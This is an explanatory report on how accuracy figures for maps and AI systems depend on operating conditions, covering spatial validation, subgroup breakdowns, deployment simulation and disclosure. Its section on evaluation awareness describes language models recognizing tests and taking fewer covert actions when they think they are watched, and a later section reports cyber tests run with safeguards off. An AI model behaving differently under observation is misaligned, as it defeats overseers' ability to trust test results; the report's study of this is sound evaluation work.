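Even when every reference label is correct, an accuracy figure applies only to the area or cases the sample represents. This is why CEOS, as mentioned earlier, warns about relying on a globally validated map in a single country. A random global sample of 2,000 points would put about ten of them in a country with 0.5% of the world's land. If the map were right at eight of those ten, its estimated accuracy there would be 80%, with a margin of error of about ±25 percentage points.

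Tyukavina and colleagues suggest checking accuracy within the country by keeping the ten sample points that already fall there and adding random ones until the estimate is precise enough. With 200 sample points and the same 80% accuracy, the margin of error would be about ±6 percentage points.

Scientists who map forest biomass or soil animals often cannot afford to collect extra points, so they usually rely on existing field plots, which cluster in well-studied places. They use the same plots to train a model and to test it by cross-validation, predicting each group of plots from the others. The result can depend heavily on how they form the groups.

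### Holding out random points or whole areas

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) examined maps of forest biomass, the weight of living trees per hectare. Two widely used maps had good validation scores but showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa. To find out why, the team built a similar model from inventories of 11.8 million trees in five countries, combined into about 60,000 pixels, each 1 km across. The model predicted biomass from 36 satellite, climate and terrain variables.

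| Test | Variation explained (R²) | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out a random tenth of the pixels | 53% | 56.5 |
| Hold out one of 44 whole areas | 14% | 77.5 |
| Ignore the variables and always predict the average | – | 82 |

Biomass in this region is similar between places up to about 120 km apart. A randomly chosen test pixel almost always has training pixels nearby, so a model can score well by reproducing the values of those pixels. Ploton and colleagues then tested 1,000 pixels one at a time, each time removing all training data within a chosen distance of the test pixel. R² was about 50% with nothing removed, 15% at 50 km and close to zero beyond 100 km. A model that used only each pixel's coordinates did about as well as the original model at every distance, which suggests that the 36 variables added little.

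In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) objected to the remedy of holding out whole areas for testing. A map's accuracy is an average over all its pixels, including those near training plots. Test points chosen at random from the whole map give an unbiased estimate of that average, even if some lie close to the training data. Holding out whole areas tests only predictions far from any training plot, which are usually the worst.

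They demonstrated this with a simulation of a 928 by 1,642 km region in the Amazon basin. They treated an existing biomass map as the truth, so they could calculate the real error of any new map. They then drew 500 training pixels, built a model, estimated its error in several ways and compared the estimates with the real error, repeating this 500 times. In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) reproduced the simulation and added new layouts of training data, including one entirely outside the area to be mapped. The table combines the two studies' main findings about estimated accuracy.

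| Training data | New random sample of the map | Random points held out | Whole areas held out | Distance-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly or at random | Unbiased | About right | Too pessimistic | About right |
| Clustered | Unbiased | Too optimistic | Usually too pessimistic | About right |
| All outside the mapped area | Unbiased | Too optimistic | Too optimistic | Too optimistic |

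The two sides partly answer different questions. Wadoux and colleagues want the average accuracy over a defined region, while Ploton's test comes closer to showing how the model would perform in a new one. Ploton's 14% is not the accuracy of a central African map, because some of that map lies close to field plots. But the plots form dense clusters with large gaps between them, and Wadoux's simulation shows that random hold-outs overstate accuracy for such data, so the 53% is probably too high. Only a random sample of the whole region could establish the right figure.

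### Matching the test to the task

The last column of the table shows a compromise by Linnenbrink and colleagues, who form the groups so that the distances from held-out points to training points resemble those from the map's pixels to training points. If most of the map is far from any plot, most held-out points are also far from the training points.

*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to a demonstration map of plant species richness in South America. R² was 71% with random hold-outs and 47% with distance-matched ones. Reducing the model from 11 variables to five raised the distance-matched R² to 52% but left the random R² at 71%, so random hold-outs alone would not have shown the improvement.

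An analyst can also keep the same groups and reweight the results, much as exposure weights adjust a benchmark average. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, did this for a map of nitrogen dioxide in Germany. Half of the 503 monitoring stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where pollution is harder to predict. When they weighted the test results to match the whole country's population density, terrain and distance from stations, the estimated error was typically 15–35% lower than with other methods. The ordinary tests had probably overestimated the error, so an unrepresentative test can make a model look less accurate than it is.

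Reweighting reduces precision, though. Most of the weight fell on a few rural stations, so the effective sample size was only 63, meaning the result was about as uncertain as one from 63 equally weighted stations. If there had been no rural stations, there would have been no rural results to reweight.

### The area of applicability

Distance-matching fails in the same way when the training data contain nothing like the place to be mapped. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed marking such places on the map. Their "area of applicability" is the area where a model's cross-validation error should hold on average. An analyst can calculate it from the model's input variables, such as temperature and rainfall, which are known for every pixel:

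1. Put the variables on a common scale by subtracting each one's mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each variable by its importance in the model, so that irrelevant ones hardly count.
3. For each pixel, find the distance d to the most similar training point. This is a difference in conditions, not a distance in kilometres.
4. Divide by the average distance D between training points. The result, d/D, is the dissimilarity index.
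5. Calculate the same index for each training point, using the most similar point in a different cross-validation group.
6. Set a threshold near the top of the training points' values, and exclude every pixel above it.

In their example, the nearest training point is 2.46 units away and the average distance is 2.29. Dividing the first by the second gives an index of 1.07. Whether that pixel is excluded depends on the threshold. The 2020 version used the 95th percentile of the training values. The version published in 2021, as *waywiser* (2023) describes it, uses the upper quartile plus 1.5 times the gap between the upper and lower quartiles. If the lower quartile were 0.1 and the upper 0.3, the threshold would be 0.6, and the pixel would be excluded because its index is well above that.

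Meyer and Pebesma tested the idea on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe. With the 95th-percentile threshold, the cross-validation error and the real error inside the area differed by only 0.002 on average, for a quantity that ranged from 0 to 1 in their worked example. Outside the area, the real error was considerably higher. These are averages, so the two errors could differ more for any one map.

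The size of the area also depends on how the analyst splits the data for cross-validation. With random groups, each training point usually has a similar one in another group, so the error and the threshold are both low, and the error applies only to a small area. Holding out whole regions generally gives a larger error that applies to a larger area. Either result can be reported soundly if the analyst publishes the error and the area together, but quoting the small error for the whole map would be a mistake.

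A single unusual training plot can bring a large area under the threshold, so Meyer, Milà and colleagues also count how many training points are similar to each pixel. The index also leaves out anything missing from the model's inputs. If those inputs cover only climate, two valleys with the same climate get the same index value even if farmers cleared one of them a century ago.

### Maps of local quality

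Many users want more than a boundary between usable and unusable areas. A local quality map gives an expected error, or a probability of being correct, for each pixel. Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, argue that nobody should publish a global map without one, partly because errors in one map carry over into maps made from it. One set of global soil maps used modeled climate maps as input, and later studies used the soil maps to make more maps. Each time, the mapmakers treated the input values as true.

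There are several ways to make a local quality map:

- **Use the algorithm's own uncertainty.** This is easy but, as noted earlier, weak evidence about conditions on the ground. Meyer and Pebesma show that a random forest, a common type of model that averages many decision trees, can give equally narrow ranges far outside its training data.
- **Interpolate between checked points.** An analyst compares the map with independent reference labels and estimates the chance of a correct label in between. The points do not have to be a probability sample, but the estimates depend on the interpolation model and are weak where points are scarce.
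- **Relate error to dissimilarity.** An analyst measures how cross-validation error grows with the dissimilarity index, then predicts the error of each pixel from its index. This captures only errors due to unfamiliar conditions, and applies only inside the area of applicability.

Tyukavina and colleagues do not accept local quality maps as a replacement for sample-based accuracy figures. For a decision about one district, a few dozen random checks in that district would usually be better evidence than a modeled estimate of the error.

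### Testing AI on new users, tools and periods

Most AI benchmarks resemble the random hold-out, so their scores may not apply to a new group of users or unfamiliar software. A developer that tunes a system on its own data can choose held-out data to match the claim it wants to make.

| Claim | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| It works on more requests of the same kind | Random requests |
| It works for new customers | All requests from some customers |
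| It works with new tools | Every task that uses certain tools |
| It will keep working next year | Everything after a certain date |

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, give the example of a flight-booking agent that developers tune on Delta's website. It should also be able to use Frontier's, which has different prices, seat maps and payment steps. They complain that researchers call agents "generalizable" on very different grounds. One study moves objects around in various indoor settings, another adds outdoor ones, and a third tries shopping and travel websites. They suggest locating each claim in a shared hierarchy of tasks, such as web use, then travel, then ticket booking.

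Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of new bookings at the ten airlines used to tune it, but only 65% at other airlines. If 70% of users' bookings are with the original ten, the expected overall success rate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 65%, or about 83%. A user who flies only with other airlines should expect 65%. The 65% may be less certain than it looks, because the 1,000 test bookings behind it cover only five airlines' websites.

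An area of applicability is harder to define for a general-purpose language model, because its training data are vast and often secret, and no short list of variables describes a request. An evaluator could instead measure how far each real request lies from the nearest test item, and decline to apply the benchmark score to requests that are far from every test item. That would be useful only if errors increase with the chosen distance, which the evaluator would have to check. As with the scanners discussed earlier, a model's internal representation may leave out the difference that causes the failure.

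### Predicting behavior from real traffic

Another approach is to test a new model on real requests before releasing it. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the older model's reply and has the new model write another. Graders look for undesired behavior and estimate how often it will occur. After the release, OpenAI can measure the same behavior in real traffic to check its forecasts.

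*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* reports results for GPT-5.4 on kinds of behavior whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while a forecast based on deliberately challenging prompts was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Challenging prompts can still reveal that a failure is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, for the same reason that flagged conversations are.

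This is encouraging evidence for tests that match real use, but it covers only safety-related behavior, and predicting the direction of a large change is easier than predicting the rate itself. It also does not show whether benchmark scores predict success at ordinary work. Epoch's trials, described earlier, suggest that benchmark scores can rank models reasonably well without showing whether any of the models is good enough.

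*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that with representative conversations, the problem of coverage largely becomes one of replaying enough conversations and detecting bad behavior in them. Both can be difficult when failures are rare. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 replies, 100,000 replays would contain about ten failures. A grader that wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000 would also flag about 100 good replies, so people would need to check the flagged ones.

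Replaying old conversations also tests the new model on the old mix of uses, but people may use a better model differently. The earlier replies in each conversation come from the older model, so the test may miss problems that build up over several of the new model's replies.

Outside evaluators seldom have access to private conversations, but they could replay public ones. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, with five of its models and graded the replies in 19 categories. It cautioned that people who volunteer to share their chats may avoid sensitive subjects, and that how people use AI has changed since the collection was made. Some failures could therefore be missing from the public data or occur there at different rates than in private conversations. The forest plots have a similar problem because they are also clustered where data were easiest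 to get.

### When a model recognizes a test

A language model may respond to signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario, whereas a map's accuracy does not depend on whether anyone is checking it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It is itself an operating condition, and it is more common in tests than in real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that when a model recognizes a test, it may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. The example below uses invented figures for a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test.

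| | Recognizes a test | Does not | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1% | 5% | |
| Share of test runs | 30% | 70% | 3.8% |
| Share of real use | 1% | 99% | 5.0% |

If the model recognized 95% of the tests, the measured failure rate would be only 1.2%, even though it would behave the same in real use. An evaluator who knew which runs the model had recognized could reweight the results, as for any other condition. But recognized tests may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being more contrived. And if the model recognized every test, the evaluator would have no data on how it behaves when it doesn't recognize one.

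Models can often distinguish test prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models with publicly available weights and found that a simple classifier could separate the two kinds of prompt using each model's internal activity. The classifier's AUROC was above 0.7 for all six models, which means that, given one prompt of each kind, it would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, an internal difference does not prove that the model acts on it.

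Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI says that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a study in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being in a test, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than one percentage point in how often they complied with requests. It also cites a 2026 study in which stated awareness had little effect on behavior. All this earlier work used English, so the findings may not hold in other languages.

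These findings can all be correct, because they concern different models, tests and kinds of awareness. For example, a model might recognize a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

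Some developers now compare tests directly with real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used an AI judge to find replies in which the model, Beam, said it was being tested. Such replies were about as common in most of the safety evaluations as in ordinary use. The exception was the jailbreak evaluation, which tests whether prompts can get a model to ignore its safeguards, so its results are weaker evidence about behavior after release. OpenAI found that, on measures of evaluation awareness, replayed conversations were much more like real traffic than traditional tests were.

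A low rate of such statements is only modest reassurance, because the judge can find only what the model writes down, and Beam's developers acknowledge that a model may recognize a test without saying so. A stronger check is to measure the same behavior in real use after release and compare it with the test result, as OpenAI does with its forecasts.

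## What appears when AI results are split by condition?

Published breakdowns often show large differences in performance between conditions. Sometimes every system does worse under the same condition and the ranking stays the same. Sometimes the ranking changes too, so the best system depends on the condition. A buyer choosing between products mainly needs to know the ranking, while someone deciding whether to use any of them needs to know how well the systems perform.

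### Faces and satellite images

The best-known early study is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test three commercial services that classified faces as male or female. A year later, in *Actionable Auditing*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on updated versions of the same services. The table shows the share of faces each service got wrong.

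| | Overall | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned men | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned women, repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

All three services did worst on darker-skinned women. The ranking also varied by group. Microsoft was the most accurate overall, but Face++ made the fewest errors on darker-skinned men. The sample included about 270 darker-skinned women, so an error rate of 35% has a margin of about ±6 points. That is precise enough to establish that the services did worse on this group, but not to rank Face++ against IBM on it.

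Most of the darker-skinned people came from different countries than the lighter-skinned ones, so differences between the countries' photographs might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South African members of parliament alone, and darker-skinned women still had the highest error rates.

The repeat test suggests that publishing the breakdown helped. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, and found error rates of 31% and 23% for darker-skinned women. The companies named in the first study were not chosen at random, so other pressures may have contributed to the improvement.

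WILDS (2021), a collection of tests by Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, includes one in which a model sorts satellite images into 62 kinds of building and land use. The model was trained on images taken before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onward. Accuracy was 53% overall but 32% in Africa, where it was lowest. The gap between regions became large only when the images were also newer than the training data, so testing either condition alone would have missed most of it.

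In another WILDS test, models estimated the wealth of African villages and towns in countries that were not in their training data. The correlation between estimated and actual wealth was 0.78 overall, but only 0.45 in whichever group, urban or rural, did worse. The overall correlation can be higher than the correlation in every group because it is not a weighted average of them. Here, telling towns from villages, which is fairly easy, raises a model's overall correlation even if the model cannot tell a poor village from a less poor one. In both tests, ordinary training did at least as well in the worst group as three methods designed to make models more robust.

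### Face recognition and its threshold

Face recognition compares two photographs and produces a similarity score. The operator declares a match when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. A higher threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones.

In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published the largest official comparison of face recognition accuracy across demographic groups. It tested 189 algorithms on 18 million photographs of 8 million people. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more, while missed match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. Most algorithms had their highest false match rates for people from East Asia, West Africa and East Africa. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, so the ranking of algorithms depended on whose faces they compared.

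A single threshold can cause such gaps. If photographs of different people tend to get higher similarity scores in one group than in another, the same threshold produces more false matches in that group. Britain's National Physical Laboratory found in 2023 that the live facial recognition system used by two police forces had no statistically significant racial imbalance in false alarms at a threshold of 0.6 or above. At lower thresholds, it produced more false alarms for Black people. However, false alarms are so rare at 0.6 or above that a test of that size could easily miss a real difference.

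The laboratory later tested the tool that British police use to search a national database of photographs. At a low threshold, searches for people who were not in the database wrongly returned a candidate 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the rate was 9.9%. *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that police leaders had raised the threshold to reduce this bias, then reversed the decision when forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Accuracy and bias figures for this tool therefore mean little without the threshold used.

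### Languages and writing styles

Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) built *MMLU-ProX*, a benchmark with the same 11,829 difficult multiple-choice questions in each of 29 languages. They tested 36 language models and found gaps of up to 24 percentage points between widely used languages and those with less training data. Because the questions are the same, harder topics can't explain the gaps, although an awkward translation could still make a question harder. The maximum gap measures a difference in accuracy, so a buyer can't tell from it whether the best model in English is also the best in Swahili.

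Performance can vary a lot within English too. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite test questions in the style of invented people. They combined each of 100 short character descriptions with each of 12 attributes, such as an age group, a native language or a level of education, to make 1,200 personas. They instructed the model to keep all the information and add none, and a further check removed any rewritten passage that no longer contained the answer. They then gave the questions to ten models with publicly available weights.

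The table compares the quarter of personas whose questions the models answered best with the quarter whose questions they answered worst. The last column shows how consistently the same personas were hard for different models.

| Test | Average gap reported | Example: Qwen-3-32b | Correlation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 20 | 0.14 to 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Common sense (CosmosQA) | 11 | 0.78 to 0.73 | 0.07 |
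| Data science code (DS-1000) | 28 | 0.18 to 0.12 | 0.44 |

Truong and colleagues describe the gaps as percentage points, but they are probably relative changes. Qwen-3-32b started at 18% on the coding test, so it could not have lost 28 points. Its accuracy fell by six points, a third of its original score. The effect is still considerable, but a reader who took the figures as percentage points would overestimate it several times over.

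Fourteen personas were in the bottom quarter on all three tests for at least six of the ten models. Nine were described as "less than high school-educated" and four were elderly. Their questions used simpler sentences and more expressions of uncertainty, while the models did best on dense, academic prose.

The ranking of the ten models barely changed. Truong and colleagues argue that it would change more on a crowded leaderboard, and in their simulation using the coding test's public leaderboard, a model's change in position ranged from a fall of 19 places to a rise of 14. But the simulation changed one model's score and held the others fixed. If the same personas are hard for all the models, their scores fall together and the ranking changes less. This objection is strong for the questions about passages, weaker for code, and weakest for common sense, where there was little overlap in which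 personas were hard for each model.

These personas are a language model's imitations of how people write, and Truong and colleagues say they do not represent real groups. The study is good evidence that writing style affects scores, but an evaluator would need questions written by people who left school early to learn how well a model serves them.

### Task length, difficulty and repeated runs

Real agents, like the example agent in earlier sections, do worse on longer tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR tested models on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on them. The models of early 2025 succeeded almost every time on tasks that took people under four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best, succeeded 50% of the time on tasks that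 took people about 50 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks that took about 15 minutes.

Newer models handle much longer tasks, so those lengths are out of date, but each length still needs a stated success rate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the same measure for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. The lengths themselves differ between the two levels. By February 2026, the estimated doubling time at 80% reliability had fallen to 4.7 months. That estimate is for a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and a larger budget might allow longer tasks.

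A success rate can also hide how consistent an agent is. τ-bench (2024), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, has agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline, and repeats each task. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had a 61% chance of success and the attempts were independent, it would have completed only 0.61⁸, or about 2%, of the tasks all eight times. So the tasks must have differed greatly, with the agent nearly always completing some and usually failing others. Someone who could identify the reliable tasks could safely give the agent more work than the average suggests.

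Difficulty is a natural condition to split results by, but someone has to define it. The security company Irregular tested two OpenAI models on finding weaknesses in real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the results by difficulty.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 49 points |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 15 points |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 22 points |
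| Elite | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

GPT-6 Astra did better at every level except elite, where neither model solved any tasks. Changing the mix of levels therefore wouldn't reverse the ranking, but it could greatly change the size of the improvement. A suite of only easy tasks would show an improvement of 49 points, and one of only elite tasks would show none. Both models also did slightly better on hard tasks than on medium ones, so the labels don't match how difficult the tasks were for the models. That could be chance if there were few tasks at each level, or the tasks people find hard may not be the ones models fail most often.

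Good figures by area of business are harder to find. *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,000 simulated outcomes for four kinds of agent in health care, finance, marketing, law and customer service. The team, from the AI company Writer, ran no agents and generated the outcomes from assumed success rates, with a difficulty adjustment for each domain. In the simulation, the best kind of agent completed 88.8% of its tasks, and all four did worst in law and finance because the team had assumed those domains were hardest. The paper can illustrate a format for reporting, but it provides no evidence about real agents.

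In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used a language model, checked by experts, to screen 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks. They looked for realistic public-sector tasks, linked together as in an actual process, with results that included cost and fairness. No benchmark met all their criteria. These criteria are demanding, and a benchmark can be useful without meeting them all. Still, officials will seldom find published scores that show how an agent treats different groups of citizens.

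### When the test conditions change the meaning

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated company network, which has stronger security than its earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

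All three models ran with their cyber safeguards off, and AISI says the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

Each of these conditions affects a different claim. Someone worried about theft of the model or users defeating its safeguards would want the result with safeguards off, while someone judging the public version would want it with safeguards on. A company with a security team would need to know what happens when defenders respond, but AISI has said that its test networks lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. This test covered one of the four combinations of safeguards (on or off) and defenders (present or absent).

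The result is strong for that combination. GPT-5.6 Sol also had its safeguards off and never succeeded, so removing safeguards was not enough to make the network easy. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, by the method described earlier for tests with no failures. Even so, the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be chance.

Tests of chatbots on election questions show that results can depend on the interface. In early 2024, the AI Democracy Projects tested five models and judged about half of their answers inaccurate. Quartz reported that Meta called the findings "meaningless" because the testers had used Llama 2, a model for developers, instead of Meta AI, the product the public uses. Meta said that most of Meta AI's answers to the same questions directed people to state election authorities. Google objected that the testers had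 used a developer version of Gemini without the election restrictions in its consumer app.

The companies had a point about what voters would see, but the findings were still meaningful because other businesses build products on developer versions, and their customers may ask about elections too. Meta's own check also counts something different. Suppose a developer version answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong, while the consumer app refers people elsewhere on 60 questions and gets 10 of the other 40 wrong. The share of all questions answered wrongly falls from 40% to 10%, but the share of given answers that are wrong falls only from 40% to 25%. An evaluator should run the same questions through both interfaces and report correct answers, wrong answers and referrals separately. Testing every company through its developer interface could also change the ranking, since it would penalize companies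 that put most of their safeguards in the consumer app.

Even with the interface settled, an overall error rate depends on the questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* gives a breakdown from the same study:

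| Type of question | Answers with an error |
|---|---|
| Lasting topics | 26% |
| Breaking news | 44% |
| Economy, prices and tariffs | 27% |
| Iran and war powers | 45% |
| Relevant to voting | About a third |

If the first two rows split the same set of election questions, breaking news must have made up a little over half of them for the average error rate to be 36%. A voter who asks about breaking news a fifth of the time can expect errors in about 30% of answers. These figures pool four chatbots, so they show a change in the overall error rate but not how the chatbots rank.

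ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, is better designed for comparing conditions. It tested the default consumer versions of six models on 20 questions for each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish, for 400 answers per model and 2,400 in all. Every question appears in both languages, so a gap between them cannot come from one language getting harder questions. If a model is right 80% of the time, its score in each language, based on 200 answers, has a margin of error of about ±6 points. Its score for one state in one language is based on only 20 answers, and the margin of ±18 points is too wide to rank states.

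### Why a good model can score unequally

A model can perform differently across groups without treating any of them badly, although people often interpret such a gap as a sign of bad treatment. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), by Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, mostly researchers at Google, shows that this interpretation can be wrong even with unlimited, representative data and the best possible model.

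Suppose a model predicts who will fall ill, and gives each person's exact risk based on everything in their medical record. In one group, half the people have a 10% risk and half have a 90% risk. In another, half have a 40% risk and half 60%. If the model predicts illness whenever the risk is above 50%, it will be right 90% of the time in the first group and 60% of the time in the second. No model could do better with the same records. A developer could equalize the scores by making predictions worse for the first group, but that would help nobody. Looking for information that separates high and low risks in the second group would be more useful.

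Equal scores can be just as misleading. Suppose doctors diagnose everyone who has a disease in one group but only half of those who have it in another. A model that reproduces the medical records perfectly would score 100% in both groups, yet it would miss half of the sick people in the second. These misses would not be detected, because the same records serve as the answer key.

Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what, to work out which performance gaps to expect between groups. They consider a model's inputs, the outcome it predicts and each person's group. Groups can differ in four basic ways, and real data may combine them.

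| What differs between groups | What stays the same | What accounts for a gap |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | What each input implies about the outcome | The inputs |
| What an input implies about the outcome | The mix of inputs | The risk score, if the model is the best possible for each group |
| How common the outcome is | What a case with that outcome looks like | The outcome, if the model does not use the group |
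| What a case with that outcome looks like | How common the outcome is | The risk score, if the model is the best possible for each group |

The classifier used earlier to illustrate kappa fits the third row. Its user's accuracy was much lower in the region where the class was rare, but among cases with the same true outcome, it performed equally well in both regions.

### Matching the cases

To find out whether a difference in cases explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the results. The evaluator chooses a control variable V, such as difficulty, and gives each case in the whole population a weight w equal to the probability that a case with that value of V belongs to the group in question. The weighted average then has the group's own mix of V:

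M = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

T = group's average score − M

Here m₁ is the result for the first case, such as 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong. If T is close to zero, the difference in V accounts for the gap. The method resembles the adjustment that matched human drivers to Waymo's routes and hours.

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions in English and 1,000 in Spanish. It correctly answers 95% of simple questions and 70% of complex ones in both languages, but a larger share of the Spanish questions are complex.

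| | Simple questions | Complex questions | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800, 95% right | 200, 70% right | 90% |
| Spanish | 400, 95% right | 600, 70% right | 80% |

The raw results show a gap of 10 points. Of the 1,200 simple questions, 400 are in Spanish, so each simple question gets a weight of 1/3. Of the 800 complex questions, 600 are in Spanish, so each gets a weight of 3/4. The weighted totals are 400 simple and 600 complex questions, which matches the Spanish mix. The weighted accuracy is 80%, so T is zero and the gap disappears.

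Matching can also reveal a gap that the averages conceal. Suppose the same assistant gets 85% of simple questions and 60% of complex ones right in Yoruba, and 80% of the Yoruba questions are simple, perhaps because people have given up asking it complex ones. Its overall accuracy in Yoruba is 80%. That equals the Spanish figure, although the assistant is 10 points worse in Yoruba on both kinds of question. If Spanish speakers asked the Yoruba mix, accuracy in Spanish would be 90%. (T compares each group with a population that includes it, so here it would understate the 10-point difference. Comparing one group directly with another avoids this.)

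A gap that disappears after matching still affects people. The Spanish speakers get a wrong answer twice as often as the English speakers, whatever the reason. A report needs the raw figure so that Spanish-speaking customers know what to expect, and the matched comparison so that the developer knows to work on complex questions instead of Spanish.

Pfohl and colleagues point out that a badly trained model can pass this check as easily as the best possible one, so matching does not prove that the model is good either. For example, the assistant might get only 70% of complex questions right because its developer gave little thought to Spanish-speaking customers and so collected few complex examples. This neglect would affect Spanish speakers most, but T would still be zero.

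The choice of V also matters. If an evaluator called a question complex whenever the assistant tended to fail on it in Spanish, matching would remove the problem it was supposed to detect. Truong and colleagues avoided this mistake. Each persona kept a slightly different set of questions after the check for missing information, so some personas might have ended up with easier ones. To correct for this, the team sorted the questions into ten groups by how well all the models did on the original wording, then reweighted each persona's results to the same mix of difficulty groups. This measure of difficulty did not depend on any persona's style.

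Matching on everything the model sees fails when the groups hardly overlap. For example, the text of a question shows what language it is in, so no English question has the same input as a Spanish one. Pfohl and colleagues show that in such cases, controlling for the inputs appears to explain any difference between the groups. Comparisons between languages need either the same questions in translation or a control that means the same thing in each language, such as a question's subject or an expert's rating of its difficulty.

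Pfohl and colleagues tried their method on US census data, split by race and ethnicity. The tasks included predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 and whether a person had public health insurance. Differences in the inputs explained much of the variation in performance between groups for income, but generally not for insurance. For insurance, adding race or ethnicity as an input improved predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that people with the same recorded facts had different chances of having public insurance depending on their group, so matching on those facts could not remove the performance gap.

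Reweighting can't correct for cases that are missing for reasons the data don't record. If Yoruba speakers ask fewer complex questions, an evaluator can correct for that as long as the logs contain some. But if Yoruba speakers stop using the assistant after it gives them a wrong answer, the logs will contain too high a share of successes at every level of difficulty. Matching on difficulty wouldn't remove that bias, so the evaluator would have to model why people leave or test the assistant on a fresh sample of questions.

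## What must developers disclose about operating conditions, and what do they disclose?

Customers and outside researchers can make comparisons like these only if a developer publishes results by condition, or at least the data behind them. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) made the best-known proposal for such disclosure, a one- or two-page "model card" that accompanies a trained model. They pointed to precedents in other industries. Electronics manufacturers supply datasheets that show how a component performs under different test conditions, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring clinical trial results by age, race and gender.

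### What a model card should contain

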